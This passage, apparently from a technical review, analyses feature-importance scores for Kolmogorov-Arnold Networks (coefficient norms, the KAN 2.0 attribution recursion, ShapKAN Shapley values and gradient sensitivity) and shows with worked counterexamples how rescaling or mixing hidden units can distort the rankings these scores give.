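The sparsity penalty of Liu, Wang and colleagues removes part of the ambiguity. It increases with the average absolute output of each edge. Shifting a curve so that its median is zero minimizes that average, so the penalty discourages arbitrary shifts. It also discourages large curves that cancel each other. Splitting a curve 30/70 between two units does not increase the total size, but the entropy term favors keeping the curve whole. In the multiplication family, the total size of the inner curves is proportional to t + 1/t if x and y have the same distribution, so penalizing size favors t = 1.

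Multiplying a unit's inner curves by 0.1 and adjusting the outer function to compensate cuts the penalty on those curves to a tenth. The penalty on the outer edge does not rise, because its outputs stay the same. The total penalty therefore always favors smaller inner curves, and only something else, such as the outer base branch or the end of training, can stop them from shrinking. If they shrink enough, all of the unit's incoming edges fall below the pruning threshold of 0.01, and pruning deletes a unit that the predictions depend on. Horowitz and Mammen avoided this kind of problem by designing a smoothness penalty that has the same value for every shifted or rescaled version of a function.

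Initialization gives a better reason to take spline sizes seriously. Liu, Wang and colleagues draw the starting spline coefficients at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, so every feature begins with a nearly flat spline. A spline that ends up large has probably grown because growing reduced the loss. But the starting sizes are still a design choice. Rigas, Alexandridis and Verma (2025), in *Initialization Schemes for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared several schemes and found that one with adjustable power laws performed best overall. Researchers who adopt it for accuracy also change the starting splines.

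A fixed grid would also limit rescaling, since an outer function could not stretch far beyond its grid. In the standard design the grid follows the incoming values, which weakens that limit. The grid also affects how simple the curves look. In the B-spline language model from *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, the grid had only two intervals, so each of the 884,736 edge functions in the feed-forward layers was a combination of the same six functions. The paper attributes much of the curves' apparent simplicity to this small basis, since even random weights would have produced it.

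There is some evidence that training favors certain splines strongly enough to make the scores more consistent. Akazan and Mbingui found that their KAN scores selected reproducible sets of features when they trained on different parts of a dataset, even without a sparsity penalty. But networks trained the same way can share a bias, so only experiments that check the selected features themselves can show whether the scores track relevance.

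## Scores from the size of the spline coefficients

The simplest KAN importance scores add up the sizes of a feature's spline coefficients. You can compute them from the trained parameters alone, without data or gradients, so they depend heavily on how the network is parameterized. Akazan and Mbingui define two versions, KAN-L1 and KAN-L2. *Intrinsic and Post-hoc Interpretability of Gaussian-Based Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (De Luca, Di Nardo and colleagues, 2026) also summarizes first-layer coefficients as one number per feature, in a KAN that predicts California house prices using Gaussian bumps instead of splines.

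### Definitions

Let c_qjk be the coefficient on bump k in the curve from feature j to hidden unit q, and let θ_j be the list of all such coefficients for feature j. The two scores are the norms of this list:

KAN-L1: ‖θ_j‖_1 = Σ_q Σ_k |c_qjk|

KAN-L2: ‖θ_j‖_2 = √( Σ_q Σ_k c_qjk² )

Akazan and Mbingui then divide each score by the sum of all the features' scores, so that the results add up to 1. Their networks have 2n + 1 hidden units for n features. With 10 features and eight coefficients per curve, each score therefore summarizes 21 × 8 = 168 coefficients.

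One advantage of these scores is that they don't depend on a feature's units. If you convert both a temperature and its grid from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the spline keeps the same coefficients.

### Coefficient size and the energy of a curve

Akazan and Mbingui justify KAN-L2 by relating the coefficients to the average squared height of the curve over the data, which they call its energy. Squaring a weighted sum of bumps gives products of pairs of bumps, so the energy of a single curve ψ with coefficients θ is

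E[ψ(x)²] = Σ_k Σ_l c_k c_l E[B_k(x) B_l(x)] = θᵀGθ

G is the Gram matrix, whose entry in row k and column l is the average product of bumps k and l. If λ_min and λ_max are its smallest and largest eigenvalues, then

λ_min ‖θ‖² ≤ E[ψ(x)²] ≤ λ_max ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Akazan and Mbingui conclude that "up to fixed constants" the norm is proportional to the energy. But the inequality only keeps the ratio of energy to squared norm between two limits. For the ratio to be constant, every bump would need the same energy and the average product of any two different bumps would have to be zero. Neighboring B-spline bumps overlap and are never negative, so their average product is positive wherever there are data in the overlap.

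For the cubic grid with five intervals between −1 and 1, and a feature spread uniformly over that range, λ_min is about 0.00013 and λ_max about 0.18, so two curves with the same KAN-L2 score can differ in energy by a factor of about 1,400. One score must be at least 38 times the other before the inequality guarantees that KAN-L2 ranks two such features correctly by energy.

The table gives the scores and energies of five curves on this grid. The last column gives the variance, which is the energy minus the square of the curve's average height.

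| Coefficients c_0 to c_7 | KAN-L1 | KAN-L2 | Energy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating between 1 and −1 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Rising evenly from −1 to 1 | 4.57 | 1.85 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Only c_3 = 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.056 |
| Only c_0 = 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |

When the coefficients alternate, neighboring bumps largely cancel, and the curve stays between −1/3 and 1/3. The coefficient c_0 has little effect because its bump lies mostly outside the grid. For the first four curves, the ratio of energy to squared norm is between about 0.007 and 0.125, a much narrower range than the eigenvalues allow. The extreme ratios require large coefficients at the ends of the grid.

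A similar measure from spline theory, the condition number of the basis, describes how loosely the size of a curve is tied to the size of its coefficients, after adjusting for the widths of the bumps. Zhong (2026), in *An improvement on B-spline basis condition number*, cites a bound of k·2^k for splines of order k, or 64 for cubics, which have order 4. Zhong's own bound is lower only at very high orders. *Error analysis for local coarsening in univariate spline spaces* (2023) describes the underlying result as an equivalence of two norms, meaning each is at most a constant times the other. Equivalence is useful for proving that an algorithm is stable, but it isn't enough to determine which of two features with similar scores has the larger curve.

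### When the data leave gaps

The limits also depend on the data. Akazan and Mbingui say that G is well-conditioned, meaning λ_max is not too many times λ_min, when the inputs are standardized and the knots (the grid points, including the extra ones at each end) are regularly spaced. *Optimal Sup-norm Rates and Uniform Inference on Nonlinear Functionals* (2015) bounds the eigenvalues when the data cover the whole range of the grid and the knot spacings are not too unequal. Many tabular features do not cover their range. A yes/no feature takes only two values, so at most two of the eight eigenvalues of its Gram matrix are above zero, and λ_min is exactly zero. Its coefficients can grow in at least six independent directions without changing the curve at any data point.

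In the simulations of Liu, Chatzi and Lai, the inputs to an outer function often left parts of its grid almost empty. Because of these gaps, a least-squares fit without limits on the coefficients would have used values as large as 7,680, while the limits were all below 10. Such large coefficients can leave the training error unchanged or even lower it. The inner coefficients never exceeded 2.02, but the features were uniformly distributed and left no large gaps.

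Gradient training usually has a milder problem. If no data fall under a bump, its coefficient has zero gradient and stays at its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. The norm still includes that value, although the network didn't learn it.

### A flat curve can outscore a sloping one

Energy is also the wrong target for an importance score, because it includes the constant part of a curve. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and two features. All eight coefficients for feature 1 equal 1, and those for feature 2 rise evenly from −1 to 1:

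−1, −5/7, −3/7, −1/7, 1/7, 3/7, 5/7, 1

The curve for feature 1 is a flat line at height 1, so changing that feature never changes a prediction. The curve for feature 2 is the sloping line 5x/7. Yet feature 1 has the larger norm under both definitions: 8 versus 4.57 for KAN-L1, and 2.83 versus 1.85 for KAN-L2. If neither edge has a base branch, feature 1 receives 64% of the normalized importance under KAN-L1 and 60% under KAN-L2. Both scores therefore fail the test that an ignored input should score zero.

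The example assumes that the feature's values stay within the grid. In timekan, a KAN software library, the default grid runs from −1 to 1. Standardized features often fall outside that range, since about a third of normally distributed values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. Eight equal coefficients give a curve that is flat inside the grid and falls to zero by −2.2 and 2.2, unless the user moves the grid to fit the data.

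Training can produce such offsets even for irrelevant features. Hidden units in timekan's layers have no constant term, so any offset in a unit's input has to come from the inner curves. The heights of the bumps add up to one at every point in the grid, so within one hidden unit, the gradients for a curve's eight coefficients have the same sum for every feature, provided the splines have the same scale weight. If a higher input to the unit would reduce the loss, plain gradient descent raises the curves of relevant and irrelevant features alike. This can give large coefficients even to a feature that has the same value in every row, such as a corner pixel that is always blank.

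### Rescaling one hidden unit can reverse the ranking

Consider a network with two features and two hidden units. The coefficients in each curve have the following L2 norms, and each total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

| | Into unit 1 | Into unit 2 | KAN-L2 before normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 1 | √(9 + 1) = 3.16 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 2 | √(1 + 4) = 2.24 |

Now multiply both curves into unit 1 by 0.1, including their base branches, and stretch the unit's outer function to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, but the scores change:

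| | Into unit 1 | Into unit 2 | KAN-L2 before normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.3 | 1 | √(0.09 + 1) = 1.04 |
| Feature 2 | 0.1 | 2 | √(0.01 + 4) = 2.00 |

Feature 1's share falls from 59% to 34%. Dividing by the total over all features does not prevent this, because it cancels only a factor that applies to the whole first layer. If the entries were L1 norms, the totals would change from 4 and 3 to 1.3 and 2.1, so the ranking would reverse under KAN-L1 too.

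Feature 1's norm is three times feature 2's in the first unit and half of it in the second. Rescaling the units can therefore give feature 1 any KAN-L2 score between half of feature 2's and three times feature 2's, but nothing outside that range. If feature 1 had the larger norm in both units, no choice of scales could put feature 2 ahead. So you can check whether rescaling could reverse a ranking by comparing the features unit by unit, although other rewrites of the network might still reverse it.

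The mathematical motivation in Akazan and Mbingui's appendix does not address rescaling. They write the network as a weighted sum of terms σ(Σ_j ψ_qj(x_j)), with the same function σ for every hidden unit. If σ is a fixed curve such as a sigmoid, multiplying a unit's inner curves by 0.1 changes the predictions, so their sizes have a definite meaning. But in a standard KAN each unit has its own learned outer function, which can undo the change.

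### KAN-L1 rewards spread-out coefficients

The coefficient lists (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L2 norm of 2. Their L1 norms are 2 and 4, so KAN-L1 gives a higher score to the second list, where the magnitude is spread across all the coefficients.

Akazan and Mbingui describe the opposite behavior in their appendix, where they write that KAN-L1 "emphasizes sparsity over basis functions" and that features whose effect is concentrated on a few knots receive higher values. This description may come from the L1 norm's usual role as a penalty. Adding the norm to a training loss favors concentrated coefficients because they have a smaller norm, but when the norm is the score, the same coefficients score lower.

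For K coefficients with a fixed L2 norm, the L1 norm is smallest when only one is nonzero and largest when all have the same absolute value. The largest value is √K times the smallest, which is a factor of 2.83 for a single curve with eight coefficients and about 13 for a feature with 168.

Eight equal coefficients make a flat line, which has no effect, yet this line gets the highest possible KAN-L1 score among single curves with the same KAN-L2 score. The four-number example shows this if each list is read as the coefficients of a cubic spline on a grid with a single interval. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) gives a flat line and (2, 0, 0, 0) gives a curve that falls from 1/3 to 0, but KAN-L1 scores the flat line twice as high.

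### What the norms leave out

Neither norm includes the base branch, so an edge whose output comes entirely from that branch scores zero. An almost flat edge can also get a high score if its spline nearly cancels the base branch.

The base function, SiLU, is only slightly curved between −1 and 1, so the base branch can carry much of a roughly linear effect. Akazan and Mbingui's plots show an example from breast cancer data, where KAN-L2 ranked the average number of inward-curving segments in the outlines of cell nuclei among the three most important features. For this feature, the base branch supplied an almost straight line and the spline supplied most of the bend. A norm of the spline coefficients therefore tends to favor features with curved effects over features with linear ones, though this depends on how training divides the effect between the two branches.

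In the timekan library, each edge has a separate scale that multiplies all its spline coefficients, like the weight w_s in the original design. By default, these scales start at random values between −1/√n and 1/√n for a layer with n inputs. A score computed from the stored coefficients alone therefore omits a factor that differs from edge to edge. The library's optional sparsity penalty also uses the unscaled coefficients, and a comment in the code calls it a "dumb simulation" of the original penalty on edge outputs. Training can lower this penalty without changing the curve, by shrinking the coefficients and increasing the scale.

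The norms also do not account for the outer functions or any later layers. If the outer function of unit 2 in the rescaling example were flat, changes in unit 2 would not affect the output, but feature 2's score would still include its norm of 2 there.

### Repairs

Centering handles the flat curve by subtracting each curve's average over the data before measuring it. Because the bumps add up to one inside the grid, subtracting m from every coefficient lowers the whole curve by m. The flat curve with eight coefficients of 1 then scores zero, while the sloping line keeps its score of 1.85. After centering, shifting a curve no longer changes its score, but rescaling still does, as Liu, Chatzi and Lai's identifiability result implies.

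Gram weighting replaces the sum of squared coefficients with θᵀGθ, the curve's actual energy. It weights c_0 and c_3 according to their effect on the data. The score stays the same if the coefficients change without changing the curve at any data point, or if you refit the curve exactly on a finer grid. The plain norms change with the grid. The straight line y = x, for example, has a KAN-L2 score of about 2.6 with five grid intervals, 2.7 with ten and 3.2 with twenty. This dependence on the grid matters little if all features have the same grid, but it makes scores from different networks hard to compare.

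Centering and Gram weighting together give the variance of the curve. You can compute it without the Gram matrix by running the data through the edge and taking the variance of its outputs. If you use the whole edge function, this also includes the base branch. *CoxKAN* penalizes large coefficients but prunes edges based on their average absolute output.

The repaired score depends on the data as well as the parameters. Fan, Wang and colleagues show how much this can matter for scores of hidden units in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025). They trained KANs with five hidden units on inputs between −1 and 1, then scored the units on the full range and on each half, repeating the experiment 50 times for each of four functions. Rankings from the original KAN pruning score, which uses the average absolute outputs of edges, varied widely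 between the ranges. Rankings were more consistent when they were based on each unit's average contribution to the network's output across different combinations of the other units.

Fan and colleagues treat such sensitivity as a defect, and it may well be one when pruning a network that will be used on new data. But it can be correct when scoring features. If a curve is flat below zero and steep above it, the feature has no effect in a dataset of negative values but may have a large effect in a dataset of positive values. Anyone using a data-weighted score should therefore compute it on the data they are asking about.

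Correcting for rescaling requires a separate normalization for each hidden unit. You can center the curves that feed into a unit, then divide them all by the square root of their total variance, as in Liu, Chatzi and Lai's result for a single unit. If the norms in the rescaling example are treated as standard deviations of the curves, this normalization gives the features scores of 1.05 and 0.95 before and after the change of scale.

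This repair gives every unit the same total weight, so duplicating a unit can change the ranking. Replacing unit 2 with two copies, each with half of the original outer function, does not change the predictions, but the normalized scores become 1.14 and 1.30, and feature 2 moves ahead.

| Measure of a feature's curves | Unchanged by shifts | Unchanged by an exact refit on a finer grid | Unchanged by rescaling a unit | Unchanged by splitting or mixing units |
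|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-L1 or KAN-L2 | No | No | No | No |
| Centered norm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gram-weighted norm | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both, which gives the variance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Variance, normalized in each unit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In a network with one hidden unit, the variance is enough, because dividing by the total over all features cancels the unit's scale. With several units, equal weighting is hard to justify even if nobody duplicates a unit, because a unit with an almost flat outer function counts as much as one that produces nearly all of the output. A score can weight the units by their effect on the prediction only if it also uses the outer functions.

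## Scores from how much each edge's output varies

The sparsity penalty and pruning rule of Liu and colleagues already measure edges by their outputs instead of their coefficients. For N rows of data, the size of an edge function φ is its average absolute output:

|φ|_1 = (1/N) Σ_s |φ(x^(s))|

where x^(s) is the edge's input in row s. Researchers still use this measure. *PH-KAN* (2026), which builds KANs into models of physical systems, prunes by the sizes of incoming and outgoing edges. *KAN-SR* (2025), a method for recovering formulas from data, interprets the average absolute output as the degree to which each input contributes.

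The measure covers the whole edge function, so it includes the base branch and the spline scale that coefficient norms leave out. But an edge that outputs a nonzero constant still gets a positive score. The flat line at height 1 from the last section has size 1, while the sloping line 5x/7 has size 0.36 when x is uniform between −1 and 1.

*KAN 2.0* raises a different objection, that the measure "only considers local information". Like the coefficient norms, it ignores what later layers do with an edge's output. The paper therefore proposes a score computed backward from the network's output.

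### The attribution score as a recursion

The attribution score uses standard deviations (sd) over the data, one for each edge's output and one for each node's value. Every output node starts with a score of 1. Two rules then apply, layer by layer, until the calculation reaches the inputs:

edge score = (score of the node the edge feeds) × sd(edge output) / sd(value of that node)

node score = sum of the scores of the node's outgoing edges

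For a two-layer KAN with one output, write u_q for the sum arriving at hidden unit q. The two rules combine into one formula:

score of x_j = Σ_q [ sd(g_q(u_q)) / sd(f) ] · [ sd(ψ_qj(x_j)) / sd(u_q) ]

The first ratio measures how much unit q varies relative to the prediction, and the second measures how much feature j varies relative to everything entering the unit.

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Hidden unit 1 receives 3x_1 + 4x_2 and passes it on unchanged. Hidden unit 2 receives 12x_1 + 5x_2, but its outer function is zero everywhere. The network therefore computes f = 3x_1 + 4x_2, which has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5.

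We compute the scores backward from the output. Unit 1's outer edge has a standard deviation of 5, so the unit scores 5/5 = 1. The value arriving at unit 1 also has a standard deviation of 5, so its two incoming edges score 3/5 and 4/5. Unit 2's outer edge does not vary, so the unit scores 0, and therefore so do the edges into it.

| | Into unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of x_1's edge | 3 | 12 | 15 |
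| Standard deviation of x_2's edge | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Attribution score of x_1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Attribution score of x_2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Adding up the edges' own standard deviations would put x_1 first. The attribution score correctly puts x_2 first.

The squares of the two scores, 0.36 and 0.64, are exactly the main effects of x_1 and x_2. This happens whenever independent features reach the output through one active unit with a linear outer function. In that case, a feature with a score of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the output's variance, and it is the squared scores that add up to 1, not the scores.

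### Tests on functions with known answers

*KAN 2.0* compares the new attribution score with the original edge size on two formulas. In a network trained on exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²), many active first-layer edges led to hidden units with inactive outgoing edges. Plotting edges by attribution score faded out these first-layer edges and left a cleaner graph.

The other formula was (x_1² + x_2²)² + (x_3² + x_4²)². All four features matter equally if they have the same distribution, since swapping the features within a pair, or swapping the pairs, leaves the formula unchanged. The original edge sizes made x_3 and x_4 look more important than x_1 and x_2, while the attribution scores were equal for all four.

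Rescaling can cause this error. A network can compute x_1² + x_2² in one hidden unit and 3(x_3² + x_4²) in another, as long as the second outer function divides by 9 after squaring. The edge outputs for x_3 and x_4 are then three times as large, but every feature's attribution score is 0.5 with or without the factor of 3.

The library's own tutorial, *Interpretability 4*, gives numbers for a function with unequal features, x_1² + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3³, plus a fourth input with a coefficient of zero. If the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, you can calculate the square root of each feature's share of the variance and compare:

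| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score in the trained network | 0.892 | 0.516 | 0.108 | 0.004 |
| Square root of the true variance share | 0.860 | 0.499 | 0.109 | 0 |

The agreement is close, and the irrelevant input scores almost zero. But the task was easy for this score. The network had five hidden units, and the tutorial also reports scores for one of them alone. These are almost identical to the scores for the whole network, so nearly all of the network's computation went through that unit.

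*KAN 2.0* also uses the score to remove inputs. Its example has 100 inputs between −1 and 1 and the target

y = Σ_i x_i² / 2^i, with i running from 0 to 99

According to the paper, only the first five inputs have significantly higher scores after training, and pruning keeps those five. The number five comes mostly from the tutorial's threshold of 0.03. For independent uniform inputs, the square roots of the true variance shares are 0.866, 0.433, 0.217, 0.108, 0.054 and 0.027, and they keep halving. The threshold falls between the fifth and sixth values, but there is no natural gap there. The cut is still sensible because the first five inputs account for 99.9% of the variance.

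In the tutorial's run, pruning kept those five inputs and a sixth from far down the list, whose true coefficient is practically zero. The score may still have accurately reflected how the network used that input. The test loss was 1.7 times the training loss, which suggests that the network had fitted some chance patterns in the training sample, possibly using the irrelevant input to do so.

### Rewrites that leave the score alone

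The attribution score avoids several problems with coefficient norms. Shifting an inner curve does not change its standard deviation, and the factor from rescaling a unit cancels in the ratio. Neither change affects the outer edge's output.

Duplicating a unit also leaves a feature's total score unchanged. If two copies each have half of the original outer function, each gets half of the original score. Under the last repair in the previous section, which normalized every unit to the same total weight, duplication could change the total.

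### Mixing can change the score by any amount

The recursion adds only positive numbers, so it does not account for paths that cancel. For f = x_1 + x_2, again with independent features of variance 1, a network with one hidden unit gives both features a score of 1/√2, or 0.71. A second network has two hidden units that pass on their inputs unchanged. The first receives 3x_1 + x_2 and the second −2x_1, so this network makes the same predictions.

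The output has a standard deviation of √2. Because the outer functions are linear, the standard deviations of the hidden sums cancel out of the formula, so each edge's score is its own standard deviation divided by √2. Feature 1 scores (3 + 2)/√2 = 3.54 and feature 2 scores 1/√2 = 0.71.

The hidden curves need not be large for this to reverse a ranking. In the second example below, the two hidden sums are uncorrelated, the outer functions multiply them by 0.8 and 0.6, and x_1 accounts for 92% of the variance:

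| Function | Hidden sums | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 | x_1 + x_2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| x_1 + x_2 | 3x_1 + x_2 and −2x_1 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| 4.8x_1 + 1.4x_2 | 4.8x_1 + 1.4x_2 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 4.8x_1 + 1.4x_2 | 3x_1 + 4x_2 and 4x_1 − 3x_2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A feature that has no effect on the output can even rank first. If x_3 enters one unit as 5x_3 and the other as −5x_3, the two terms cancel and the output is still x_1 + x_2, but x_3 scores 10/√2 = 7.07.

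When the outer functions are linear, mixing can only inflate a score above its one-unit value. A researcher who finds several nearly linear outer functions can therefore merge those units before scoring by summing each feature's curves, weighted by the outer slopes. For an additive function of independent features, the squared scores should add up to 1, so a total well above 1 is a warning that the scores are inflated. In the tutorial's network, the total was 1.07.

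Merging does not help with the family of multiplication networks from the section on rewriting, xy = ((tx + y/t)² − (tx − y/t)²)/4, because their outer functions are quadratic. If x and y are independent standard normal variables, both score 1 at t = 1, but at t = 2, x scores 2.92 and y scores 0.73. Multiplication nodes like those *KAN 2.0* introduced avoid the problem because each factor gets the node's full score.

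The sparsity penalty discourages large curves that cancel, so networks trained with one should suffer less. The score itself offers no such protection.

### The outer function's shape and dependent features

In a network with one hidden unit, the unit scores sd(f)/sd(f) = 1 whatever its outer function is, so the feature scores describe only the sum inside the unit. For exp(sin(πx_1) + x_2²) with independent uniform inputs, the scores are 0.92 and 0.39, which square to 0.85 and 0.15. The true main effects are 0.74 and 0.18, and the total effects are 0.82 and 0.26. The ranking is right, but the scores would be the same if a linear function replaced the exponential, which would remove the interaction between the features. *KAN 2.0* uses a different test, for separability, to detect interactions.

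The attribution score also ignores the shape of the outer function, which can be more serious. Suppose x_1 is uniform between −1 and 1, x_2 is a coin flip with values −1 and 1, and the hidden unit receives x_1 + 2x_2. This sum is always between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. If the outer function equals −1 throughout the lower interval and 1 throughout the upper one, the prediction is just x_2, but x_1 still scores 0.28 because it makes the hidden sum vary. So even with a single hidden unit, the score can fail the test that an ignored input should score zero. It is certain to pass only when all of the feature's own curves are flat, or when they lead only to units that score zero.

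Dependence between features also changes what the scores mean. In the suppressor example, a network that computes x_1 + x_2 with one linear unit gives x_1 a score of 1.41 and x_2 a score of 1. The squared scores, 2 and 1, are in the same proportion as the increases in loss from shuffling each feature, 4 and 2. The score therefore measures the model's reliance on x_2, even though x_2 is useless by itself. If two features are near-copies and enter with opposite signs, their sum barely varies, and both scores can be very large.

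### Shapley values for hidden units

Fan and colleagues presented ShapKAN at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. It is meant for pruning, so it scores hidden units ("neurons" in the paper) instead of features. They point out that pykan, the software library accompanying the KAN papers, overwrites its stored edge outputs every time data pass through the network. Its scores are therefore computed from whichever data came last.

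The method borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint profit among players. The players here are the neurons in one layer. For any subset S of them, the value v(S) is the average prediction when only the neurons in S feed the next layer:

v(S) = E[ prediction using only the neurons in S ]

A neuron's Shapley value is the average of v(S with the neuron) − v(S) over all orders in which the neurons could join, where S is the set of neurons that joined earlier. ShapKAN calculates this exactly for layers with fewer than eight neurons. For wider layers, it samples random orders, optionally pairing each with its reverse to reduce noise. It then prunes neurons whose Shapley values are close to zero, starting at the lowest hidden layer and moving up.

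The table gives the multiplication results from the experiment with different input ranges in the last section, as average scores over the 50 runs, in percent:

| Test inputs | Original pruning score, neurons 1 to 5 | ShapKAN score, neurons 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 19, 45, 23, 4, 9 | 27, 49, 14, 1, 9 |
| −1 to 0 | 56, 28, 27, 6, 15 | 21, 55, 14, 2, 9 |
| 0 to 1 | 48, 34, 33, 6, 14 | 23, 55, 13, 1, 8 |

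ShapKAN ranks neuron 2 first and neuron 1 second in every range, while neuron 1 moves from third place to first under the original score. The paper presents both sets of scores as percentages, but the original scores for the two half ranges add up to 132 and 135. Averages of true percentages would add up to 100, so those rows must have a different divisor. This doesn't affect the rankings within each row.

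Fan and colleagues then pruned three of the five neurons and retrained. The test error was 0.00031 when they kept neurons 1 and 2, which ShapKAN chose, and 0.00055 when they kept neurons 2 and 3, the original score's top two over the full range. The original score would have narrowly selected neurons 1 and 2 as well if computed on either half of the range. On the other three functions, ShapKAN's errors were 1% to 16% lower, but each gap was smaller than the standard deviation of the original method's errors.

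The difference was clearer in a separate test, in which the researchers scored neurons on half the input range, pruned the networks, and fitted formulas to the remaining curves. Pruning by ShapKAN's scores recovered the correct formula, x_1·x_2 plus a constant, while pruning by the original score gave −0.01x_2 + 0.01e^(x_1) plus a constant, which is wrong. The test used one trained model per task because a person has to choose the formulas.

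### What the average prediction misses

All four of these test functions used networks with one hidden layer. There the printed definition becomes much simpler than the Shapley formula suggests. The prediction is the sum of the outer functions' outputs, so v(S) is the sum of their averages over S. Adding neuron q to any subset raises v by the same amount, and therefore

Shapley value of neuron q = E[ g_q(u_q) ]

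The combinations of other neurons don't affect the score, which is the neuron's mean contribution. A neuron whose contribution averages zero therefore scores zero, however much that contribution varies.

Suppose one neuron outputs x_1, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and another always outputs 5. The definition gives them scores of 0 and 5, so pruning by these scores would remove the neuron that produces all the variation and keep the constant one. The KAN 2.0 scores for the same neurons are 1 and 0. Moving a constant from one outer function to the other changes the Shapley values without changing any prediction, so ShapKAN's scores also depend on how the function is represented. "Shift-invariant" in the paper's title refers to changes in the range of the data.

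The multiplication scores are consistent with this reading. The average of x_1·x_2 is zero over inputs symmetric around zero, so the neurons' mean contributions must roughly cancel. Neuron 2's 49% almost equals the other four neurons' combined 51%, as expected if its mean contribution had the opposite sign to theirs.

A Shapley value based on the loss would not have this problem. Fan and colleagues describe that version, with v(S) equal to minus the average loss, but they use the average prediction because it does not require labeled data. The average prediction also behaves differently in deeper networks, where later layers transform the neurons' outputs nonlinearly and one neuron's contribution can depend on which others are present.

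ShapKAN does not rank features. Fan and colleagues do not apply it to the input layer because removing a feature from a coalition requires a model of how the features are distributed given one another. They say the method would essentially reduce to existing Shapley methods that work for any model if it were applied there.

### Different formulas for the same score

People who apply KANs often report the library's feature scores but disagree about what those scores are. Part of the confusion comes from *KAN 2.0*, whose printed recursion has inconsistent subscripts. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the ShapKAN researchers, suspect typographical errors and print a corrected version, based on intuition and the code, in their soil carbon paper, *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)*.

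Their version replaces the standard deviation with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, and starts from each output's variance instead of 1. With one output, the new starting value multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't affect rankings. Switching to the mean absolute deviation can affect them, because it gives relatively lower scores to curves that are flat for most rows and jump for a few.

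Pham, Chhibber and Kinnunen (2026), in *Explainability by Design*, trace fake speech to the system that generated it. They write the KAN 2.0 recursion with standard deviations but make a small error in one summation index. Their KAN has no hidden units and connects 50 properties of speech generators directly to 17 generators, so mixing between units cannot distort the scores.

According to *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Spatially Independent Multispectral Land Classification* (2026), the library's scores come from the spline functions and "the associated functional coefficients". That wording could describe a coefficient norm, but the KAN 2.0 score uses the coefficients only indirectly, through the edges' outputs.

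Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues (2025) give a third description in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. They multiply the absolute outputs of the edges along each path from an input to the output, then add up the paths and normalize. The KAN 2.0 score is also a sum over paths, but it multiplies ratios of standard deviations. Under the formula of Fronzi and colleagues, multiplying one unit's inner curves by 0.1 and adjusting its outer function to compensate cuts every product through that unit to a tenth. The KAN 2.0 score prevents this by dividing by each node's standard deviation. If the published values came directly from the library, they are less sensitive to this rescaling than the paper's formula implies.

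Dai, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension*, describe the score as the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to each edge function. They trained a KAN with four features and five hidden units to distinguish two phases of a quantum system. A node only adds its inputs, so a small change in any incoming edge has the same effect on the loss, and their formula must give all the edges into one node the same score. But their table lists scores of 0.006, 0.174, 0.001 and 0.002 for the four edges into the first hidden unit.

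The KAN 2.0 recursion fits that table much better. Under this recursion, the scores of the edges into any node must add up to at least the node's score, because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. The five edges into the output add up to 1.001, just above the output's score of 1. The edges into each hidden unit also add up to slightly more than the score of its outgoing edge, for example 0.182 against 0.175 for the first unit. The scores in the table were almost certainly computed with the KAN 2.0 recursion rather than the formula given for them.

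Dai and colleagues compared their features by counting edges with scores above 0.03. Under the KAN 2.0 definition, you can instead add up the scores of each feature's edges, which gives 0.65 for the Shannon entropy, 0.30 for the logarithm of the inverse participation ratio, and about 0.04 for each of the other two. The top two features both measure how widely a quantum state spreads over the possible configurations, so another equally accurate network might divide the score between them differently.

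## Scores from gradients

The attribution score adds up positive numbers, so it can credit a feature whose paths through the network cancel. The gradient of the prediction keeps the sign of each path, and opposite effects cancel before anyone takes an absolute value. Akazan and Mbingui base their third score, KAN-SI (for "sensitivity integral"), on this gradient. It averages the absolute slope of the prediction over N rows held out from training, then multiplies by the spread of the feature:

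KAN-SI of x_j = s_j · (1/N) Σ_s |∂f/∂x_j at row s|

The factor s_j is either the standard deviation of x_j or its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values. Multiplying by s_j cancels the units, since converting a length from meters to centimeters divides the slope by 100 and multiplies the spread by 100. The choice of s_j matters for sparse features. If a feature is zero in 80% of rows, its interquartile range is zero, so the score that uses it is also zero, even if the network's output depends strongly on the feature.

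### The chain rule in a KAN

In a two-layer KAN, the slope of the prediction is a sum over hidden units, where u_q is again the sum arriving at unit q:

∂f/∂x_j = Σ_q g_q′(u_q) · ψ_qj′(x_j)

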